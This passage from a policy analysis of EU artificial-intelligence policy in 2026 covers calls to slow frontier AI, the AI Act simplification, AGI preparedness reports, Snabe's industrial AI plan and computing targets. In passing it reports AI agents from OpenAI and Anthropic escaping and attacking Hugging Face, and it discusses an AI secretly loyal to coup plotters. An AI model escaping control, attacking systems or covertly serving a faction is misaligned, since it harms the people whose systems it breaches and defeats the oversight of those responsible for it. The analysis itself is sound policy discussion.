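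These arguments are better than her disputed forecast of May 2025 because she cited events that had happened and a particular ability, hacking, that testers can measure. But she still relied on company leaders to conclude that development should slow down. Their statements were slightly stronger evidence this time, since a call to slow down attracts investors less than a promise of human-level reasoning does. They are still weaker evidence than they appear, because a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead.

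Reports differed on how much the Commission president had proposed. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters story, described her as backing calls for a pause, but in the lines it quotes she spoke of slowing down and pacing the frontier. The initiative listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) is more modest still. It would bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, so it involves no new law or target for the pace of progress.

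Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verification and early warning. This work may be more useful than the meeting, because governments cannot tell whether a company has slowed down without verification.

Members of the European Parliament gave her idea a mixed reception. Sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). In the break-even illustration, this dispute is about the share of the loss that the EU could avert. The EU can deny a foreign developer access to its valuable market, but it cannot stop a training run in California.

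### What followed by December

The EU's heads of state and government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research contributed to modern AI, and from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

The leaders made no public decision on the pace of development. Before the meeting, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said they would explore the balance between regulation and innovation, as Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine* reports. Afterwards, European Council President António Costa said the EU wanted a leading position in AI and safe, responsible use of it, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The leaders agreed to return to the subject on 5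 February 2027.

There is no clear public sign that von der Leyen's discussion with the frontier labs had taken place by early December. It may have happened privately, since the Commission was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes. Those contacts also made the invitation awkward, because the Commission wanted the companies' help in slowing down AI while it considered formal proceedings against two of them.

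Efforts to speed up European AI were much more visible. On 30 November von der Leyen received a plan from Jim Hagemann Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI. According to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*, he warned that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action and proposed raising its share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. His four ways to speed up progress include simpler rules, but also certification of AI models. The Commission will decide on its next steps in March 2027.

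At about the same time, six national leaders and the heads of eight large companies promised in Paris to accelerate European AI. French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to go faster and could win the race, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Von der Leyen attended and complained that the United States and China had restricted access to the best technology over the past year.

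On 3 December, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control in a video message to a conference on adopting AI. But she named society's ability to adapt as the greatest obstacle and said Europe would use AI wherever it could help, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). She still acknowledged the risks she had stressed in September, but her warnings had not led to any measure to slow the development of frontier AI.

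### The simplification of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus arose from a different concern. European companies had been asking for more time since at least July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. Both companies later joined the Paris pledge.

Lawmakers explained their reasons in the recitals, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them, and these delays had made compliance more expensive than expected. The lawmakers maintained that the changes would not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

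The final law did several things:

- It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.
- It weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only to take measures that support their learning.
- It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some AI counts as high-risk. A feature meant only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies.
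- It banned AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

The delay had a sensible motive, because a company that must comply before the standards exist may spend a lot on the wrong measures. But because of it, an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software in early 2027 cannot yet rely on those duties. The claim that protection stays the same is therefore hard to accept for the delay itself, even if it proves true afterwards.

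Amnesty International and the other signatories had objected to both the content of the Commission's proposal and the process behind it. The Commission had published no impact assessment and, in their view, had not consulted the public properly. They warned that people would lack timely protection from biometric identification and from AI in schools. They also feared that bodies that defend fundamental rights would find it harder to obtain documents from companies and public institutions.

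They won one partial victory. The Commission had wanted to drop a requirement that providers register certain systems in a public database if they decide the systems are not high-risk. The Parliament and the Council restored it, but both left out some of the information providers had to register, such as the reason for the exemption.

The Parliament approved the law on 16 June, three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The three institutions had already agreed on the text. Two right-wing groups tabled 14 amendments, but none passed. The amendments would hardly have changed the rules for the models behind those agents, so members would probably not have voted differently after the attack.

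### Slower development and lighter rules

In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) backed slowing frontier AI and praised 12 simplification proposals, which she said were saving about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. She also wanted to increase Europe's computing power "massively", according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen respalda ralentizar la IA de frontera* (2026). Are these three aims compatible?

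A government could reasonably support both slowing frontier AI development and the Digital Omnibus, because the two policies apply to different companies. Slowing the frontier would restrict the few developers that train the most advanced models. The Digital Omnibus mostly helps the far larger number of companies that build or use ordinary AI systems.

Von der Leyen suggested such a division herself. She said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. But she also said that Europe needed its own AI capabilities to protect its national security. If those capabilities include frontier models, Europe would be competing to develop frontier AI while wanting others to slow down.

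A hypothetical example shows why other countries might be suspicious. Suppose European developers are a year behind and AI everywhere doubles some measure of ability every four months, so Europe is three doublings behind. If the leaders slow to one doubling every eight months and Europe does not, Europe gains one doubling every eight months and catches up in two years. An American official could conclude that Europe wanted the slowdown in order to win. The proposal would be more credible if it bound Mistral as well.

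The US government has already resisted much smaller demands. Its ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September that he would support a partnership on AI, but that Washington would not allow American companies to be regulated so heavily that they could not beat China, El Balad reports. President Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI safety. Several American company leaders therefore agreed with the EU, but their government opposed it. The companies can slow down voluntarily without Washington's consent, but they may not continue to do so if they see Chinese rivals catching up.

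Slower development might need a lighter rule in one area, competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit "technical development". If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train their next models more slowly, they could face a competition case in Brussels. The treaty allows exceptions, but these have to benefit consumers, and the companies would want to know in advance whether safety counts as such a benefit. The Commission could tell them, which would support a slowdown more concretely than a discussion would.

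Almost everything else about a slowdown would require stricter supervision. Each company would be tempted to cheat, because a secret training run would be most valuable while its competitors were waiting. The AI Office would need early notice of large training runs, access to models before release and staff who could check the companies' claims. The simplification law does not prevent this, but Snabe's plan again asks for simpler rules. If the Commission extended simplification to the most advanced models, it would lose the means to verify the slowdown it had asked for.

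## Should European security and economic planning assume AGI?

European governments should prepare for AGI without assuming that it is coming. The cheapest preparations, such as hiring AI experts and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, would be useful even without AGI. Larger decisions, such as how many processors to buy and when, depend much more on when AGI might arrive. The Commission wants Europe to focus more on using AI well than on leading its development. This approach makes sense if AI improves slowly, but if AGI came early, it would work only as long as foreign companies and their governments let Europeans use the best models.

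### How AGI could shift power

The economic argument in the RAND Europe report by Negele and colleagues is that the number of workers limits how much a country can produce, but if machines could do all human work more cheaply, a country could add workers by building data centres. It could then outgrow its rivals and also decide who else may use its AGI and on what terms.

This argument needs more than their own definition of AGI, which covers only most economically useful cognitive work. Suppose AI did 60% of the work in an economy at almost no cost, and people moved into the remaining 40%. Output could rise to at most:

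1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times its old level

Growth would then slow until AI could do more of the remaining work. An economy 2.5 times larger would be an enormous change, but labour would still be limited.

Economists disagree about even the rough size of the effect. Negele and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects AI to add only 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, and others who predict growth well above 10% a year. If one country grew at 10% a year and an equally rich one at 1.5%, the gap after ten years would be a factor of:

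1.10¹⁰ / 1.015¹⁰ ≈ 2.2

On Acemoglu's figures, a country that missed out on AI entirely would end up less than 2% poorer than it could have been.

Economic strength could also become military strength. AI could speed up intelligence analysis, planning and logistics, and control so many drones that their quantity would matter more than their quality. An army could hide its real units among many decoys. Some writers expect automated research to produce new weapons faster than an enemy could adapt. They compare this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better technology overwhelmed one of the world's largest armies. Critics reply that Iraq's army also had poor training, command and morale. Negele and colleagues add that new technologies rarely give one side a sudden, decisive advantage.

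AGI could cause conflict before it exists, because a government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead might rush its own project and cut back on safety tests, or sabotage the rival's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. Critics doubt that a country could reliably disable a rival's project, and think the attempt could make a crisis worse.

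Power could shift within countries too. If AI replaced most paid work, wages might collapse while income went to the owners of models and data centres. A small group might also use AI to seize power. A coup normally depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part, but an AI secretly loyal to the plotters would not refuse. Negele and colleagues acknowledge that the case for this danger is mostly theoretical.

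They conclude that neither explosive growth nor a military revolution is inevitable. Defence ministries routinely prepare for wars they consider unlikely, so this uncertainty is no reason to leave AGI out of their plans, but the plans should still make sense if neither change happens.

### Is Europe prepared?

Negele and colleagues judge Europe's preparedness by asking whether its governments understand frontier AI, whether it has the resources and bargaining power to compete, and whether its policies fit together.

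They think the United Kingdom is well ahead of the EU in understanding the technology. Its AI Security Institute started with about €113 million and could hire outside the usual civil service rules. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, although it covers far more people and has stronger legal powers. It has no mandate on defence. France's institute for AI security does work on national security, but it is a consortium of existing bodies, and critics fear rivalry between them. Germany had AI units in several ministries but no such institute.

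The report's figures on Europe's competitive position date from 2025 or earlier. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* and Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* give newer figures from the plan that Snabe, the envoy for industrial AI, presented in November 2026. Digital Watch's *EU's 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress* has the Commission's latest figure on businesses.

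| Measure | Negele and colleagues | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's share of AI computing | About 5% | Less than 5% |
| Europe's share of AI investment | About 6% of start-up funding | 5–6% of private investment |
| Number of leading models | 3, against 40 from the US and 15 from China | 2, against 59 from the US and 35 from China |
| EU businesses using AI | 13.5% | Nearly one in five |

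Only the last row shows a clear improvement. The two model counts may follow different rules, since the newer one includes the United Kingdom and the older one leaves out London-based Google DeepMind. The 5% is a rough estimate from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. Europe has many public supercomputers, so its true share may be lower.

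Negele and colleagues also estimated that the best European models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The importance of such a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR once estimated, a model 6 to 12 months behind can handle tasks 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter than the leader can. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the gap is:

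2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times, to 2^(12/4) = 8 times

A European developer could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. It would also have less money to spend on catching up. OpenAI had annual recurring revenue of $10 billion by June 2025, while Mistral, the leading European developer, had revenue of $30 million in 2024.

Negele and colleagues found growing ambition but little coordination in European AI policy. Several Commission departments and 27 governments run parts of Europe's AI plans without shared assumptions about how fast AI will improve. One department could be buying processors for a leap towards AGI while another plans pensions on the assumption that office work will hardly change. Tax measures also need unanimity, so a single government can block them. The Commission wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but it had committed only about €7 billion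 of new public money by late 2025.

### Europe's bargaining power

Every AI developer depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines or maintenance from a country that denied Europe access to AGI.

The threat would be less effective against the United States, the country most likely to control the first AGI. ASML relies on an American division for its lasers, and Europe relies on the US for military protection, cloud services and energy. The US could retaliate in any of these areas. National governments also decide most export controls, so the EU could not make the threat without the Dutch government.

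Europe's other advantage is its market. As training becomes more expensive, developers will need customers abroad, and the EU has about 440 million consumers. The EU could make market access conditional on a guaranteed supply of the best models. But a company can keep that promise only if its government lets it. Negele and colleagues point out that a Biden administration rule, since revoked, limited chip exports to 18 EU countries and controlled access to the inner workings of closed models. If the US government imposed these controls on allies over the AI of 2025, it could impose stricter ones over AGI.

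### A Draghi report for AGI

Negele and colleagues' main recommendation is that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. They want someone with great political authority and technical credibility to lead the work, with a strong team and the independence to reach unwelcome conclusions. The team would finish "within months rather than years" and present the results to Europe's heads of state and government at a dedicated event.

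The report would answer three questions:

- how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign
- how it can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change
- how it can strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity

The team would also have to say which tasks belong to the EU and which to national governments. This matters most for defence, where the Commission can do little by itself.

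Negele and colleagues recommend another report, which may look like a way of avoiding decisions. They argue that either investing too early or failing to secure AI that Europe badly needs could be very damaging. A common set of assumptions would also help departments that now plan for different futures.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, the EU had implemented only 11% of Draghi's nearly 400 recommendations, or about 44, when the institute wrote the paper. His report was little more than a year old in late 2025, which partly explains the low figure. But a team that thinks AGI could arrive around 2030 can't wait long for results, so it would do better to make ten recommendations, each with a named official and a deadline, than 400.

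Von der Leyen did ask an outside figure, Jim Hagemann Snabe, for a report in June 2026, but on a narrower subject. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* says his task is to advise her on industrial AI, including data centres and chips. He planned to deliver a traditional report in March 2027, but B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he presented a shorter "blueprint" on 30 November because AI was moving too fast to wait. Key4biz writes that the full report is still due in March.

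An AGI report would have the same problem, because a team could finish in nine months and find that its chapter on AI capabilities was already out of date. The team could deal with this by updating its assumptions twice a year and recommending in advance what should change if AI progresses faster or slower than expected.

### Using AI before leading it

Von der Leyen set out the rival strategy in her 2026 State of the Union speech, saying that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without developing it. Two private seminars had prepared the Commission for this, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites Politico. On 28 August a Commission AI expert told the commissioners' heads of cabinet to start from the most valuable uses of AI, then identify and remove the obstacles to them. The examples included rules for testing self-driving vehicles and a digital "copilot"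 for farmers. Snabe gave the commissioners themselves a similar message on 4 September.

The expert also asked the heads of cabinet which of their assumptions would fail if cognitive work became drastically cheaper. The question was effectively about AGI, though it didn't use the term. The budget commissioner, for instance, would have to ask what happens to tax revenue if companies pay for software instead of salaries.

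Snabe's plan has ten initiatives, six of them on uses of AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, defence and space, and robotics. He argues that AI in the physical world needs engineering knowledge, industrial data and places to use it, and that Europe has all three. In The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*, a Reuters story, he gives Europe "roughly 12-18 months" to act. According to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, he also wants Europe to set up a chip design centre and to develop specialised industrial models rather than try to match American and Chinese frontier models at any price.

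Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which could benefit if Europe spends more on industrial AI. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into his appointment after campaign groups complained. Snabe suspended several other roles, including one advising Google Cloud. The Commission says it checked for conflicts of interest, but it has not published the findings, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Someone who has run industrial companies probably knows what factories need, but Snabe's position makes it important for people without a stake in industrial AI to check his priorities. The public can comment on the plan until 22 January 2027.

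### The 15% target

Snabe's most ambitious figure is a 15% share of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from less than 5%. Tripling a share is much harder than tripling capacity, because other countries are building too. Start with 5 units of capacity in Europe and 95 elsewhere. If nobody else built anything, Europe would need:

0.15 × 95 / 0.85 ≈ 17 units, or 3.4 times as much as now

If the rest of the world tripled its capacity to 285 units, Europe would need:

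0.15 × 285 / 0.85 ≈ 50 units, or 10 times as much

The EU already aims to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, which would then leave its share at 5%. The Commission President mentions seven planned gigafactories in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. With 100,000 processors each, they would have 700,000 in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.

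The same target had appeared two months earlier in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). The group prioritised guaranteed access to frontier AI. It mostly discussed how to secure access to foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would cost so much, and it left out how best to encourage adoption. Snabe's plan, which starts with factories, therefore complements the group's strategy, which starts with frontier models.

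### If AGI came early

Using AI well would still matter. Negele and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries often gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economy than from inventing it. An AGI that could design a drug would still need laboratories and clinical trials. If robots improved more slowly than software, European factories and skilled workers might become more valuable.

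AGI could more easily make Snabe's advice on models obsolete. A specialised model is worth building only while general models are worse at the same job. A turbine maker might spend three years on its own design model and then find that an AGI designs better turbines from the same data. The company's data and factories would keep their value, so sharing industrial data under clear contracts is safer than building many specialised models.

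Europe's greatest weakness is that it could lose access to foreign AI. On 30 November von der Leyen warned that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". That loss would not require a hostile decision, since a developer might keep its best model for its own research. The more successfully European hospitals and factories had adopted foreign AI, the more damage a sudden loss of access would do.

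An invented example shows how the date of AGI affects the case for a European alternative. Suppose that access to the best foreign model is worth 100 units a year once AGI exists, and that a European model one year behind would be worth 60 if access were lost. Keeping the European model going costs 10 units a year. If *p* is the yearly chance of losing access, the European model pays for itself when:

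60 × *p* > 10, so *p* > 17%

With slower AI, the foreign model might be worth 20 units and the European one 16, because a year's delay matters less. The European model would then be worthwhile only if:

16 × *p* > 10, so *p* > 63%

People who agree on the chance that Washington will cut Europe off can still favour different policies because they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can reasonably trust foreign suppliers, while someone who expects it soon should be willing to pay for a European model even if it is worse than foreign ones.

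Timing is also a problem for the computing target. *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project called Europe 2031, assumes that Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% by 2031. Even then, most of the new capacity would not start operating until 2030 or 2031. Snabe's plan is still only advice, so construction would probably start later than in the scenario. The data centres would be ready if AGI arrived in 2035, but if it arrived in 2029, Europe would have little more computing capacity than it has already built.

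Adopting AI also does not by itself stop attacks. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is no better protected against an AI that breaks into its network, and may have more software to defend. In September, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly and, after the year's hacks by AI agents, called for rules on who is liable for harm caused by AI.

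### If AGI came late

The largest waste would be in computing equipment, because processors lose value quickly as better ones appear. If the EU filled its gigafactories in 2028 to prepare for an AGI that came in 2045, it would have to replace the processors several times before then. Not all the money would be lost, because scientists and companies could use the machines in the meantime. But they might need far fewer processors than an AGI project would, and cheaper ones might be enough.

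Planning for AGI would cost much less than the €20 billion the Commission wants to mobilise for gigafactories. A team of 50 people at €200,000 each would cost €10 million a year, or 0.05% of that sum. If the team's report helped the EU avoid one badly timed purchase, the savings would cover the team's cost many times over, even if AGI never arrived.

Mistakes in workforce planning would be harder to correct. Suppose a government discouraged students from training as accountants in 2027 because it expected AGI in five years. If AGI took 25 years, companies would be short of accountants for much of that time. A defence ministry that delayed buying air defences to pay for AI research could leave its country exposed to missile attacks, a serious danger while Russia is at war in Ukraine. Because AGI may not come, governments should avoid preparing for it by giving up things they certainly need.

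### Who would notice AGI approaching?

In a letter from around June 2026, 45 members of the European Parliament asked for a permanent committee on AI and robotics (Guzenina, Picierno and colleagues, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, 2026). The signatories came from four political groups, plus one independent, and included five of the Parliament's vice-presidents. They described a contest between the United States and China that included "the potential development" of AGI and eventually superintelligence.

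Guzenina and colleagues gave no date for AGI and used the term only in that passage. Most of their argument concerns jobs, healthcare, autonomous weapons and Europe's dependence on other countries. Their case for a new committee would still be good without AGI, because existing committees can easily neglect a subject that affects nearly all of them. The new committee would monitor the technology, question the Commission and help to adapt the law, but it could be slow if it had to negotiate with existing committees over who handles each file.

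A parliamentary committee would depend on others for technical evidence. The cooperation with Canada and the United Kingdom that von der Leyen promised in September could supply some of it. The British institute's researchers track warning signs in AI progress, and it has extensive access to leading American models for testing. The EU's AI Office can legally require developers to hand over information, a power that Negele and colleagues describe as unique in the world. The institute and the AI Office each have something the other needs, but they would have to agree on how to share companies' confidential information.

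An early warning is useful only if governments know what to do with it. The partners could choose a few signs in advance, such as:

- an AI completing most month-long projects in several real companies, without much help
- a leading developer reporting that AI does most of its research
- a government restricting foreign access to a new model because of its abilities

They could agree that if two of these occurred, national leaders would meet within two weeks to decide on measures their officials had already prepared. Defence ministries would have to take part, since the AI Office has no authority over military planning.

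### Measures that work on either timeline

The Centre for Future Generations, which also co-published the RAND Europe report, published *AI Preparedness*. From more than 40 policies, its researchers selected 20 that they expected to work in five different futures. These are a plateau, in which progress slows; a takeoff, in which AI improves itself; dominance by a few companies; a race between the United States and China; and cooperation between governments after a serious accident or strong evidence of danger. The researchers marked six of the 20 policies as very urgent, including hiring AI experts at salaries close to those in industry, protecting critical infrastructure with AI and making it easier to build data centres.

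This approach is better than planning entirely around one date for AGI, but the choice of policies depends on the judgement of a few evaluators. The Centre for Future Generations also warns governments not to pick from the list, because the policies depend on one another. That dependence weakens the claim that the policies are robust. The EU rarely carries out 20 recommendations together, so a policy that fails without the other 19 is risky in any future. Each of the measures below would be useful on its own, though some more than others.

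| Measure | If AGI comes early | If it comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Officials have more time to react | Officials buy and supervise ordinary AI better |
| Protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks | Stronger attackers do less damage | Present attackers do less damage |
| Prepare data centre sites with permits and power | Europe can add processors quickly | Other industries can use the electricity |
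| Secure long-term access to foreign models | Europe is less likely to lose access suddenly | Europe may have paid too much |
| Build a European frontier model | Europe has an alternative if it loses access | The model is expensive and soon out of date |

The first three are worth doing whatever one thinks about AGI. Contracts for access could include an option to buy more at an agreed price, so that Europe pays the full amount only if it needs the models. Building a frontier model is a bet on timing, but the EU could reduce the risk by funding it in stages and continuing only if the developers meet agreed targets.

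The EU could also build computing capacity in stages. Permits and grid connections take years to obtain but stay useful, while processors can be bought faster but soon become outdated. By preparing enough sites for a 15% share now and buying processors as the evidence on AI becomes clearer, the EU could respond if AGI arrives early and avoid overspending if it is decades away.
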